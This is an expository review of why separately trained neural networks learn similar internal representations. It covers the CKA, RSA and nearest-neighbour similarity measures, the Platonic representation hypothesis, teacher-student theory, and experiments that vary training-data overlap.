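# Shared training data or shared objectives: what makes separately trained neural networks represent the world alike

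## What it means for networks to converge, and what could cause it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer contains many simple units, each of which produces a number called its activation. Training adjusts the connections between units until the outputs serve some purpose, such as naming the object in a photograph. Nobody specifies what the units in the middle layers should respond to, yet networks trained separately from different random starting points often arrange their inputs internally in much the same way. Researchers call this convergence, but disagree about what causes it.

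In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) trained two networks of the same design from different random initial values on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. In a middle layer of one network, they found the two directions along which the activations varied most, and they colored each test picture by its position along them. They then plotted the same pictures along the two main directions of the other network, keeping the colors. Pictures that were close together in one network tended to be close together in the other.

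This shows that convergence happens but gives very little evidence about why. Both networks learned from the same photographs, with the same labels, in the same architecture, and any of these might be enough to produce the similarity. If the shared photographs explain it, a network trained on other pictures might group cats and trucks quite differently, and the similarity would be a fact about CIFAR-10 rather than about learning. Another possibility is that no network can handle pictures of cats and trucks well without arranging them in roughly this way. Only this kind of explanation would support a claim about what any capable learner must represent, and it would let researchers predict something about the inside of a capable network before anyone had built it.

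In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Vu and colleagues worry that models with similar representations will make the same errors and offer users less variety. Whether more varied training data would help depends on what makes the representations similar.

### Representations and three ways to compare them

A representation is the vector of activations that a network produces for an input at a specified layer. Each layer produces its own representation of the same input.

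Comparing two such vectors number by number makes no sense, since the seventh unit of one network has no particular counterpart in the other. Neuroscientists had the same problem relating brain recordings to computer models. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) called this the correspondence problem in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, and their method avoids it. Researchers show both systems the same inputs, measure within each system the distance between its representations of every pair of inputs, and compare the two lists of distances. The inputs used for this comparison, which both networks receive after training, make up the probe set. If one network takes pictures and the other takes text, each item in the probe set is a pair, typically a picture and its caption.

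Let the matrix $X$ hold the representations from one network, with a row for each of the $n$ probe inputs and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ do the same for the other. The networks may have different numbers of units. After subtracting from each column its mean, one can compute linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

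Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariation between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Rotating one network's arrangement of inputs or enlarging it evenly doesn't change the score, but stretching it along a single direction does.

A few large directions of variation can settle the score almost alone. Kornblith and colleagues make this visible by rewriting the numerator as

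$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lambda_X^{i}\,\lambda_Y^{j}\,\langle u_X^{i},u_Y^{j}\rangle^{2}$$

where each $u$ is a principal direction of variation across the probe inputs and each $\lambda$ is proportional to the variance along it. Take two networks that both have nine tenths of their variance along one direction and one tenth along another. If they agree perfectly on the large direction and not at all on the small one, CKA is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. A very high CKA is therefore compatible with complete disagreement about finer distinctions.

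Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, works on distances directly. For each network one lists the distances between all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of inputs and then correlates the two lists, usually by rank:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho\big(\mathrm{rank}(D_X),\,\mathrm{rank}(D_Y)\big)$$

$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the lists, and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The score is high when both networks rank the pairs in the same order from most to least alike. Distant pairs count as much as close ones, and in a varied probe set most pairs are distant.

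The mutual $k$-nearest-neighbor score disregards the distant pairs. For each input $i$ one finds the $k$ inputs closest to it in each network, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and averages the share that the two sets have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

We can work this through by hand with five pictures, two networks and $k=2$. Each network's chosen layer has a single unit, so it gives each picture one number.

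| Picture | Value in A | Nearest two in A | Value in B | Nearest two in B | In common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | dog, horse | 8 | dog, horse | 2 of 2 |
| Dog | 1 | cat, horse | 7 | cat, horse | 2 of 2 |
| Horse | 4 | dog, cat | 11 | cat, dog | 2 of 2 |
| Car | 9 | truck, horse | 2 | truck, dog | 1 of 2 |
| Truck | 11 | car, horse | 0 | car, dog | 1 of 2 |

The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.8. Both networks group the animals together and the vehicles together, which raises the score even though their numbers run in opposite directions. The horse is the animal closest to the vehicles in network A but the farthest from them in network B. This difference barely affects the neighbor score. On the same ten distances, RSA is 0.70 and CKA is 0.66.

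The neighbor score and CKA have different baselines, so comparing their values does not show that the networks are "more similar" by the neighbor score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that two unrelated representations have an expected neighbor score of $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbors and $n$ the number of inputs. This is 0.5 in the toy example but about 0.01 with ten neighbors among a thousand inputs, so a score that looks tiny may be well above chance. The baseline of plain CKA rises with the number of units relative to the number of probe inputs, so wide networks can look alike even when their representations are unrelated.

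The choice of layers also inflates measured similarity. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks of 24 and 32 layers offer 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance values will be higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues propose one remedy for both problems. They shuffle the rows of $Y$ so that its items no longer correspond to those of $X$, recompute whatever figure the study reports, and repeat this many times. They then count only the similarity that exceeds the shuffled values.

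### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Much of the current argument about causes goes back to a conjecture by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that networks with different objectives, data and even modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging "to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. On this view, training data are like the shadows, because pictures and sentences are different projections of the same underlying events. A network that models either of them well enough ends up modeling the events.

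They make "statistical model" precise for an idealized world of discrete events. Consider a contrastive learner, a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions its best solution satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

where $f$ is the representation, $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur within a short window, and $c$ is a constant. Two things come out close together, in other words, when they turn up together more often than chance would have it. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for descriptions. A learner with only pictures and a learner with only text then arrive at the same inner products, up to the constant, without having a single training item in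 common.

Real observations in different modalities, such as images and text, can carry different information. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech. In such cases, they expect representations to align only as far as the shared information allows. Their argument also covers only systems optimized to do well at many tasks. Specialized systems, such as one that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane, may have little in common.

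"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that convergence could be driven by larger models, deep networks' bias toward simple solutions, and the pressure of many tasks, since fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. Its main measurements use the neighbor score to compare vision models with language models. The paper points out that CKA depends on getting the exact similarity of unrelated things right, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not be important.

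The hypothesis is that strong networks come to resemble each other, and that they converge on a model of reality. Evidence for one part is not automatically evidence for the other. If every strong network learned from the same web pages, they might all converge on an excellent model of those pages, with the same omissions and distortions. The first part of the hypothesis would then be true, but the second would still be an open question. So the cause of convergence matters to the hypothesis at least as much as the amount.

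The claim that networks converge has rival versions. Gröger and colleagues limit it to "shared local neighborhood relationships", meaning that networks agree on which items are near each other, but not necessarily on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) calls convergence underspecified, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the versions can differ because they use different criteria for alignment.

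### Candidate causes

The things the two CIFAR-10 networks have in common can be removed one at a time. The most obvious is *shared samples*, meaning identical items in both training sets. Splitting the collection in half and training each network on its own half removes these. The halves still have a *shared distribution* because they come from one source, with the same ten classes in the same proportions, the same resolution, and the same style of framing.

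Any such source also reflects *shared world structure*, meaning regularities that appear in any adequate data about the world. For example, cats look more like dogs than like trucks in everybody's photographs, and cats and dogs are also often mentioned together in text. The distinction between shared distribution and shared world structure is probably the hardest in this subject to draw in practice, because every source mixes its own quirks with the world's regularities. The working test is to change the source, which should remove the quirks but preserve the regularities.

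The networks also have a *shared objective*. An objective is a loss, the quantity that training reduces, together with the targets the network has to produce. A task is one set of targets, though Li and colleagues use the word more narrowly and count each class of pictures as a task. Two networks that must both output "cat" or "truck" must both separate cats from trucks somewhere inside, whatever else they do.

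*Breadth of goals*, a separate property, is the number of distinctions that a network's tasks together require it to make. In an image collection that Li and colleagues built for their experiments, each image combines a geometric shape, a digit and a color. A network trained to name one of 8 shapes can discard the digit and the color, while a network trained on the same images to name one of 800 combinations must keep track of all three. Two networks can also have equally broad goals that are only partly the same. For example, one may learn the 80 combinations of shape and digit while the other learns the 80 combinations of shape and color. An experimenter can therefore change the objective while holding breadth fixed, but any change in breadth also changes the objective.

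The last possible cause is *architecture*, the pattern of connections a network has before any learning. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it responds to local patterns whatever it learns. This category also includes the training procedure, which for nearly all networks is gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections. Kornblith and colleagues note that in simple linear networks, gradient descent first learns the directions in which the input varies most. This could make networks somewhat alike even when their training data are very different.

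How widely we should expect networks to converge depends on the cause. If they converge because they share training samples, a data distribution or an architecture, then convergence reflects how people currently build networks, and networks built differently could learn different representations. If the cause is a shared objective, convergence should extend to any learner with that objective. If the cause is breadth of tasks, it should extend further, to any learner with enough different tasks, though narrow specialists might be exceptions. If the cause is the structure of the world, convergence should extend furthest, to every learner that has adequate data and captures the structure in it.

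Researchers try to tell the causes apart by comparing networks with some of those causes removed. In the table below, a "training diet" is the kind of input a network learns from, such as objects, faces, scenes or satellite images.

| What differs between the two networks | Shared samples | Shared distribution | Shared world structure | Shared objective | Breadth of goals | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
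| Disjoint samples from one source | removed | left | left | left | left | left |
| Training diet | removed | removed | left in part | left if the loss needs no labels | may change | left |
| Modality | identical items removed | reduced | left | usually removed | left if both have broad tasks | removed in part |
| Architecture only | left | left | left | left | left | removed |
| Task only, same inputs | left | left | left | targets removed, loss often left | left if the tasks are equally broad | left |

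No row removes shared world structure entirely. All natural data describe one world, so changing the training data only narrows the regularities that two networks can both learn. Faces and satellite images, for example, still share edges, shadows and smooth surfaces. Support for world structure as a cause therefore tends to come from removing or accounting for shared samples, shared distribution and shared architecture, then measuring the similarity that is left. This remainder is the residual convergence, and the objective, the breadth of goals and world structure all remain possible explanations for it.

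Removing possible causes of similarity one at a time can show that none of them is necessary, but not that similarity would survive the removal of several together. If two networks remain alike when they no longer share training samples, then shared samples were not necessary for the similarity. They may still have been sufficient, because a shared distribution might produce the same similarity once the samples differ.

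It is hard to isolate a cause by comparing released models, because they usually differ in several respects at once. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's architecture and objective are correlated with the kind of data and tasks it learns from. A difference that seems to come from architecture may therefore come from data.

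### Common inputs that remain

Every design in the table compares networks on the same probe set. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) observe in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that a representation results from both a trained model and the data fed to it, and that only the data are the same when two models are compared. The probe set can produce similarity even without training. Suppose half the probe pictures show snow and half show night streets. Almost any network that passes brightness along will separate the snow scenes from the street scenes, even if its connections are still random.

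Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat similarity between the raw inputs as a confounder of both CKA and RSA, strongest in the early layers. Their correction takes each network's table of similarities between inputs, subtracts the part that a linear regression can predict from the similarities of the raw inputs, and compares what remains. This corrects for similarity already present in the pixels, but the result still depends on the probe set, which determines the distinctions on which the networks can agree or disagree. The correction also does not help with inputs far from anything the models learned from, where Bangachev and colleagues remark that one can hardly expect meaningful alignment. A low score may therefore reflect the probe set as easily as the networks.

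A second common input is overlapping training data, which nobody can remove for the largest models. Li and colleagues list GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi as language models trained on parts of Common Crawl, a vast public copy of the web. They list GPT, Llama and PaLM as also trained on Wikipedia and collections of books. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar overlap among Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo. It adds that vision models such as CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from pictures with captions, were trained on substantially overlapping web data.

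In this literature, "independently trained" is a weaker claim than it sounds. Shang and colleagues use it for models with distinct architectures, objectives, optimization procedures and ways of selecting data, but not necessarily separate data sources. They consider fully independent training data unattainable at the scale of current models, and say that how to disentangle shared data from shared world structure at that scale is an open question. Two language models trained on Wikipedia's article on cats may agree about cats because they share the article or because the article describes cats accurately, and comparing the finished models will not settle which. Settling it requires either a setting where researchers choose each item that each network learns from, or a mathematical argument about what separate samples should produce.

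## What theory predicts for networks trained on separate samples

If two networks are simple enough, one can calculate how similar they should be when they share no training examples. Umar and Laio (2026) do this in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* for two small networks trained on independent samples, with all labels produced by the same rule.

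### Two students of one noisy teacher

The rule is known as the teacher, and the networks are its students. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its label is

$$y = w^{*}\cdot x+\varepsilon$$

where $w^{*}$ is a fixed list of $d$ weights and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, different for every example. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the noise. Umar and Laio scale the inputs so that it also compares the predictable part of the label with the unpredictable part. At an SNR of 1, half of the variation in the labels is noise.

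Each student computes $\hat y = W_2W_1x$. The matrix $W_1$ turns the input into hidden activations, which are the representation, and $W_2$ combines them into one prediction, with no nonlinear step in between. Each student gets its own $n$ examples with their own noise, starts from small random weights, and trains until its squared error reaches its minimum. The ratio $a=n/d$ is the number of samples per input dimension.

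A student trained in this way ends up with a very simple hidden layer. All its units carry the same number, up to a scaling factor for each unit, and that number is a weighted sum of the input's entries. The weights in this sum are, up to scale, the student's estimate of $w^{*}$. Comparing the two representations therefore comes down to the correlation $\rho$ between two estimates of the same weights. When $n$ and $d$ are both large, Umar and Laio find

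$$\rho=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\dfrac{1}{a-1}} & a>1\\[2ex] \dfrac{a\cdot\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\dfrac{1}{1-a}} & a<1\end{cases}$$

In the first line, each estimate is the teacher's weights plus an error from the noise in that student's sample. Both estimates share the teacher's weights, which produce the SNR in the numerator. The errors are independent, so they add nothing to the numerator, but they make each estimate more variable. Their average variance is the noise variance times $1/(a-1)$, which is the extra term in the denominator.

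| Samples per input dimension, $a$ | $\rho$ at SNR 1 | $\rho$ at SNR 10 | $\rho$ without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1 |

When $a>1$, only the product of SNR and $a-1$ matters, so ten times as many samples beyond the first $d$ offset a tenfold increase in noise variance.

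The correlation falls to zero at $a=1$ whenever there is any noise. This is the interpolation threshold, where a student has just enough adjustable weights to fit every label exactly, including the noise. In a sample of this size, the input barely varies along some directions, and fitting noise along them requires very large weights. These weights differ from one sample to the next and are much larger than the part the students have in common.

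With fewer samples than that, many solutions fit the labels perfectly. Gradient descent from small weights reaches the one with the smallest weights, which limits the effect of noise. But a student learns nothing about directions its sample doesn't cover, and two independent samples cover partly different directions. This partial overlap produces the factor $a$ in the second line. At SNR 1, the correlation rises from zero to about 0.17 near $a=0.59$, falls back to zero at the threshold, and then rises toward 1.

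The proof assumes that the inputs in both samples vary along the same principal directions (a shared eigenbasis), which is not exactly true of independent samples. The two formulas hold without this assumption, because the students' solutions are ordinary least-squares estimates, and computing the correlation directly from those estimates gives the same formulas. The proof also assumes that $W_1$ has the simple low-rank form described above. This assumption matters more, and it depends on the initial weights being small, since a student that starts with large weights keeps traces of them in its hidden layer. In simulations with 200 input dimensions and 100 hidden units, Umar and Laio's results agreed with the theory.

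The formula also indicates how much sharing a sample can raise $\rho$. Two students trained on the same sample would reach the same estimate, so $\rho$ would be 1 whatever the noise. At SNR 1, using separate samples lowers $\rho$ by 0.91 when $a=1.1$ but by only 0.09 when $a=11$. Sharing samples therefore matters a lot when data are scarce or noisy, and very little when they are plentiful.

### Nonlinear networks and real images

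Umar and Laio report their experiments using the conditional copula entropy, which is the amount of information that two inputs being nearest neighbors in one network gives about how close they are in the other. In the linear case it equals $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)-\tfrac12\rho^2$ for a correlation $\rho$, which is 0.02 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.46 for a correlation of 0.91. Moderately correlated representations can therefore have almost unrelated neighborhoods.

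They then added a nonlinear step, ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero. The dip in alignment moved to the point where the number of samples roughly equals the number of weights in the network, and it became shallower, so the students remained partly aligned there. Alignment still increased with the ratio of signal to noise.

They also tested photographs, training two identical convolutional networks on non-overlapping parts of CIFAR-10, with up to 25,000 pictures each. They replaced some of the labels with random ones, as a counterpart to the teacher's noise. Networks trained with fewer random labels were more alike in the last layer before the output, and similarity again dipped near the interpolation threshold. A simpler network gave similar results on handwritten digits. But both networks in each pair started from the same initial weights, which may have made them more alike.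 The experiments are therefore better evidence for the shape of the similarity curve than for how alike networks trained on separate samples become.

Umar and Laio also conclude that alignment and generalization, meaning accuracy on new data, don't always improve together. In the linear model, this depends partly on how error is measured. When $a>1$, the expected squared error on new examples is the noise variance times $a/(a-1)$. This doesn't depend on the teacher's strength, so a stronger teacher raises the alignment without changing the error. But if we divide the error by the total variance of the labels, a stronger teacher lowers it, and alignment and accuracy improve together.

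Umar and Laio's comparison of a linear and a ReLU network trained on the same data is more convincing. The linear network generalized better at nearly every sample size, as expected with a linear teacher. Yet neighbors in the ReLU network predicted neighbors in the linear network better than the reverse. Umar and Laio attribute this to the greater expressive power of nonlinear networks. A plausible reason is that the linear network had reduced each input to a single number, which was all its task required, while the ReLU network had kept more. Networks can do well at the same task while keeping very different amounts of information about the input.

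### Changing the teacher

The theorem shows that shared samples are unnecessary for convergence, at least in this model, but it helps much less in identifying what does cause convergence. The teacher's weights define the task, since they determine what the students must output. They are also the only regularity in the data, because the inputs are pure noise. The students' agreement could therefore be explained equally well by their having the same objective or by their having learned the same fact.

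Umar and Laio don't consider students with different teachers, but their model extends to this case easily. Let the teachers have weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ of equal length, let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them, and let both students have the same SNR and the same $a>1$. The common part of the two estimates is now $w_A\cdot w_B$ instead of the squared length of one teacher, and the errors are as before. So

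$$\rho = c\cdot\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\dfrac{1}{a-1}}$$

With unlimited data, the correlation between the students equals $c$, the cosine between their teachers. If $c=0.5$, the correlation is 0.45 at SNR 1 and $a=11$, and more data can raise it to at most 0.5. Two teachers chosen at random in 200 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.07 of zero, so their students would have almost nothing in common, even with the same architecture, loss, training procedure and input distribution.

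Real inputs have structure, so the similarity between trained networks depends on the inputs as well as the task. Suppose one teacher adds two input features and another subtracts the second from the first. The cosine between the teachers is zero, and if the features are independent and have equal variance, the trained students' hidden layers are also uncorrelated. If the features are still independent but the first has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, the hidden layers correlate at $(9-1)/(9+1)=0.8$.

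Apart from noise, the labels also correlate at 0.8. The way the inputs vary has made two different rules similar as tasks, so the similarity between tasks can depend on the inputs. To separate the effect of the inputs from the effect of the task, an experimenter would have to change the targets and measure how much the inputs still make the old and new targets agree.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, treat changes to the inputs and changes to the targets separately. They consider two linear networks of any depth, trained on the same items with the same labels, but with a different invertible linear transformation applied to each network's inputs. Under their assumptions, training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each correction from a few examples at a time, makes every hidden layer of one network match every hidden layer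 of the other, up to rotation and overall scale, even if the networks differ in width and depth.

Most solutions that fit the data equally well don't have matching representations. Multiplying one layer's output by any invertible matrix and having the next layer undo it leaves the predictions unchanged but distorts the representation. Ziyin and Chuang model the randomness of SGD as a small penalty on large gradients, and this penalty selects the solutions that match. They point out that this mechanism is unrelated to learning many tasks. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, breaks the perfect match, as does replacing SGD with an idealized version that takes infinitely small steps.

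Transforming the labels breaks it as well, though Ziyin and Chuang describe this as a prediction that nobody has yet confirmed by experiment. In this model, the networks can compensate for a different view of the input but not for a different target. Since both networks learn from the same underlying items, the result doesn't apply to networks trained on separate samples.

### Learning without labels

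Many networks learn from unlabeled data, so they have no teacher in common. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, on two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 photographs of faces. Given the same starting noise, models trained on different sets produced similar faces, even when one was a convolutional network and the other a transformer, a design that relates all parts of the image to each other.

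A linear model that uses only the average image and the covariances between pixels predicts much of this agreement. Two random halves of a large collection have nearly the same averages and covariances, so they produce nearly the same linear model. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by dividing the photographs so that the two halves differed in their mean or variance along a chosen direction. Models trained on these halves agreed markedly less. A good part of the similarity here comes from the shared distribution, and again does not require shared samples.

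Their theory also predicts that coarse features will become consistent with less data than fine detail. For networks trained on 30,000 faces, its predictions of which starting noises would lead to more disagreement had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the actual disagreement, which was much larger than predicted. These results compare generated images, so they are only indirect evidence about representations. A diffusion model's objective is to reproduce the distribution of its data, so changing the distribution also changes what the model has to learn.

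A theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) covers networks that learn from different modalities. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to give similar representations to two inputs that form a "positive pair", such as two photographs of one scene. A constraint prevents it from giving every input the same representation. In the idealized version, each state of the world has one picture and one caption, either of which identifies the state. If the picture pairs and the caption pairs link the same states equally often, training either network is the same mathematical problem in different coordinates. If this problem has only one solution up to rotation, the two networks' representations must match up to rotation.

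Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects to the last condition. If a positive pair always consists of two observations of exactly the same state, training doesn't constrain how different states relate to one another, so any arrangement that satisfies the other constraint is optimal. With 60 states and 8 dimensions, two optimal networks can be as badly aligned as possible, even after the best rotation.

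This objection seems mathematically correct to me, but the theorem still applies when pairs link different but related states and the solution is unique. The argument then depends on the links, which describe which states of the world go together and also define what each network has to learn. So the theorem can't distinguish a shared objective from shared world structure in this case either.

### When matching outputs fix a representation

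The results so far depend on particular models of training. Identifiability theorems avoid this by asking what follows if two networks have learned the same thing, however they came to learn it. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks whose output probabilities have the form

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

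Here $f(x)$ is the representation in the last hidden layer, a vector of $M$ numbers, and $g(y)$ is a vector that the network learns for each possible label $y$. Many image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

The proof takes a few lines. Dividing the probabilities of two labels cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves

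$$\log\frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{p(y_2\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_1)-g(y_2)\big)$$

If a second network, with representation $f'$ and label vectors $g'$, produces the same probabilities, the corresponding expression must have the same value. Each pair of labels therefore gives one linear equation relating $f(x)$ and $f'(x)$. If there are $M$ pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in each network, solving the equations gives $f(x)=Af'(x)$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input.

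The diversity condition requires enough independent pairs of labels, which takes at least $M+1$ labels, where $M$ is the number of units in the last hidden layer. A classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 therefore meets it only if that layer has nine units or fewer. If the layer is wider, equal outputs fix nine combinations of the activations and leave the rest free. A language model meets the condition much more easily because its vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

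The theorem does not require the networks to share training samples. Its conclusion holds if two separate samples are both large enough for the networks to learn the true label probabilities. But those probabilities depend both on which labels the task uses and on how the world relates them to inputs, so the effects of the task and the world remain mixed together, as they were in the teacher's weights.

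The conclusion is also limited to the last hidden layer, and the matrix $A$ can stretch some directions and shrink others. This may change which inputs are close together, so two networks with identical outputs can have low CKA, RSA and neighbor scores.

Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction with canonical correlation, which finds the best-matching linear combinations of two sets of activations and is unaffected by stretching. In networks that learned to match the upper and lower parts of CIFAR-10 pictures, the correlation rose with more data and with wider layers. Among four sizes of GPT-2, the last hidden layers were more alike than earlier ones. This supports the prediction about layers but provides little evidence about separate data, because the GPT-2 models all learned from the same text.

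Real networks never match exactly, and a near match does not guarantee similar representations. *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* (Nielsen et al., 2024) showed that models with similar and nearly optimal losses can have very dissimilar representations. The follow-up, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), measures the gap between two networks' outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each difference in log-probability by the probability of the label. It constructs pairs of networks with arbitrarily small KL divergence whose representations are far from linearly related.

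Very unlikely labels make this possible. Suppose one network gives "truck" a probability of one in a million for a picture of a cat, and another gives it one in a trillion. This adds only about 0.00001 to the KL divergence. But the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by almost 14, and the equations in the proof use logarithms, so probabilities that hardly affect the loss can correspond to large differences in the representation.

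Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that a different measure does give a guarantee. Logits are the scores $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ before conversion into probabilities. If two networks have close enough logits on average, their representations must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees close logits only if no probability falls below some floor $\tau$, and then only through the bound

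$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^{2}\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

With 50,000 possible tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful for a realistic language model.

The difference appears when researchers train one network to imitate another (distillation). Nielsen and colleagues used KL divergence to train some students to match a teacher network's probabilities, and trained others to match its logits. The students that matched logits had representations closer to the teacher's. On a set of bird images, they also preserved attributes that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's representation, while the students trained on KL divergence largely lost them. Ordinary training on labels resembles the KL version, since its usual loss differs from KL divergence only by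 a constant. If two separately trained networks have similar representations, their good predictions alone don't explain the similarity.

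## Experiments that control the overlap of data and of tasks

The linear theory predicts how much shared training samples should matter. Li and colleagues measured this in working networks. They trained networks in pairs, chose every training item to control how much the two training sets overlapped, and measured CKA in the representation that feeds the output stage. The networks in each pair had the same architecture and training sets of the same size.

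### Removing shared samples

The first set of experiments covered three kinds of network. ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, learned to name the objects in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) or TinyImageNet (200 classes). A variational autoencoder (VAE) learned to compress and reconstruct CIFAR-10 pictures. nanoGPT, a small language model, learned to predict the next piece of text in Shakespeare or in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

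Li and colleagues varied the overlap from zero to 100 percent. With pictures, they kept it equal within each class, so at 30 percent overlap, 30 percent of the cat pictures in one training set were also in the other. With text, they cut each collection into 80 blocks and gave some of them to both models. They ran the image experiments with ten random seeds and the text experiments with six, then fitted a straight line to the CKA scores. The line's value at zero overlap is the similarity that isn't due to shared samples.

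| Networks and training data | CKA with no shared items | CKA with all items shared |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| VAE, CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| nanoGPT, Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 |

These scores use test items from the same collection as the training data. For the two photograph collections, the line fits the scores almost perfectly ($R^2=0.98$), so shared samples do make the networks more alike, but most of the similarity remains without them. Two networks trained on exactly the same CIFAR-100 pictures reach only 0.57, so other differences between them, such as the random initial weights or the order of the pictures, lower the score more than training on separate photographs does.

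The ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 scored between about 0.9 and 0.95 at every overlap, so sharing pictures made little difference. CIFAR-10 has ten times as many training pictures per class as CIFAR-100, so the linear theory predicts a smaller effect. However, CIFAR-10 also has a tenth as many classes, which might explain the result instead.

The CIFAR-10 networks have a much higher CKA than the CIFAR-100 networks but a lower mutual nearest-neighbor score, about 0.06 to 0.10 compared with 0.20 to 0.25. A likely explanation is that two CIFAR-10 networks sort the pictures into the same ten groups, which is enough to produce a high CKA, but within a group, such as cats, they rarely place the same pictures closest together.

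*Dogs aren't Cars* makes this argument about CKA in general. When a probe set spans many categories, the differences between categories dominate the score, which then measures shared competence at the task more than shared representation. Restricting the probe set to dog breeds exposes the models' disagreement within a category. The paper also found that the lowest-capacity models had the highest CKA, perhaps because they could not represent anything beyond the categories.

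Some of the similarity at zero overlap may not come from learning. Cui and colleagues found that the first layers of two ResNets with random weights scored as similar under CKA. After they corrected for the raw inputs, the random networks were much less similar than a pretrained network and a copy of it that had been trained further.

This concern is greatest for the autoencoders. They score 0.99 on CIFAR-10, 0.98 on MNIST's handwritten digits and 1.00 on SVHN's photographs of house numbers, though they never trained on digits. Li and colleagues suggest that these autoencoders were too small to learn rich representations, which would explain why overlap makes no difference. An autoencoder also has to reproduce pixels, so it may mostly preserve similarities already in the pictures. Comparing untrained autoencoders on the same probe sets would show how much of the 0.99 score came from training,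 but Li and colleagues don't report this comparison.

The same concern applies to the ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. When trained on no shared pictures, they score 0.67 on MNIST and 0.57 on SVHN, both higher than their 0.45 on CIFAR-100. They seem unlikely to have learned more in common about digits than about the objects they trained on. Digits on plain backgrounds probably vary in fewer ways, so the networks' representations of them can differ less.

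### Removing shared classes and corpora

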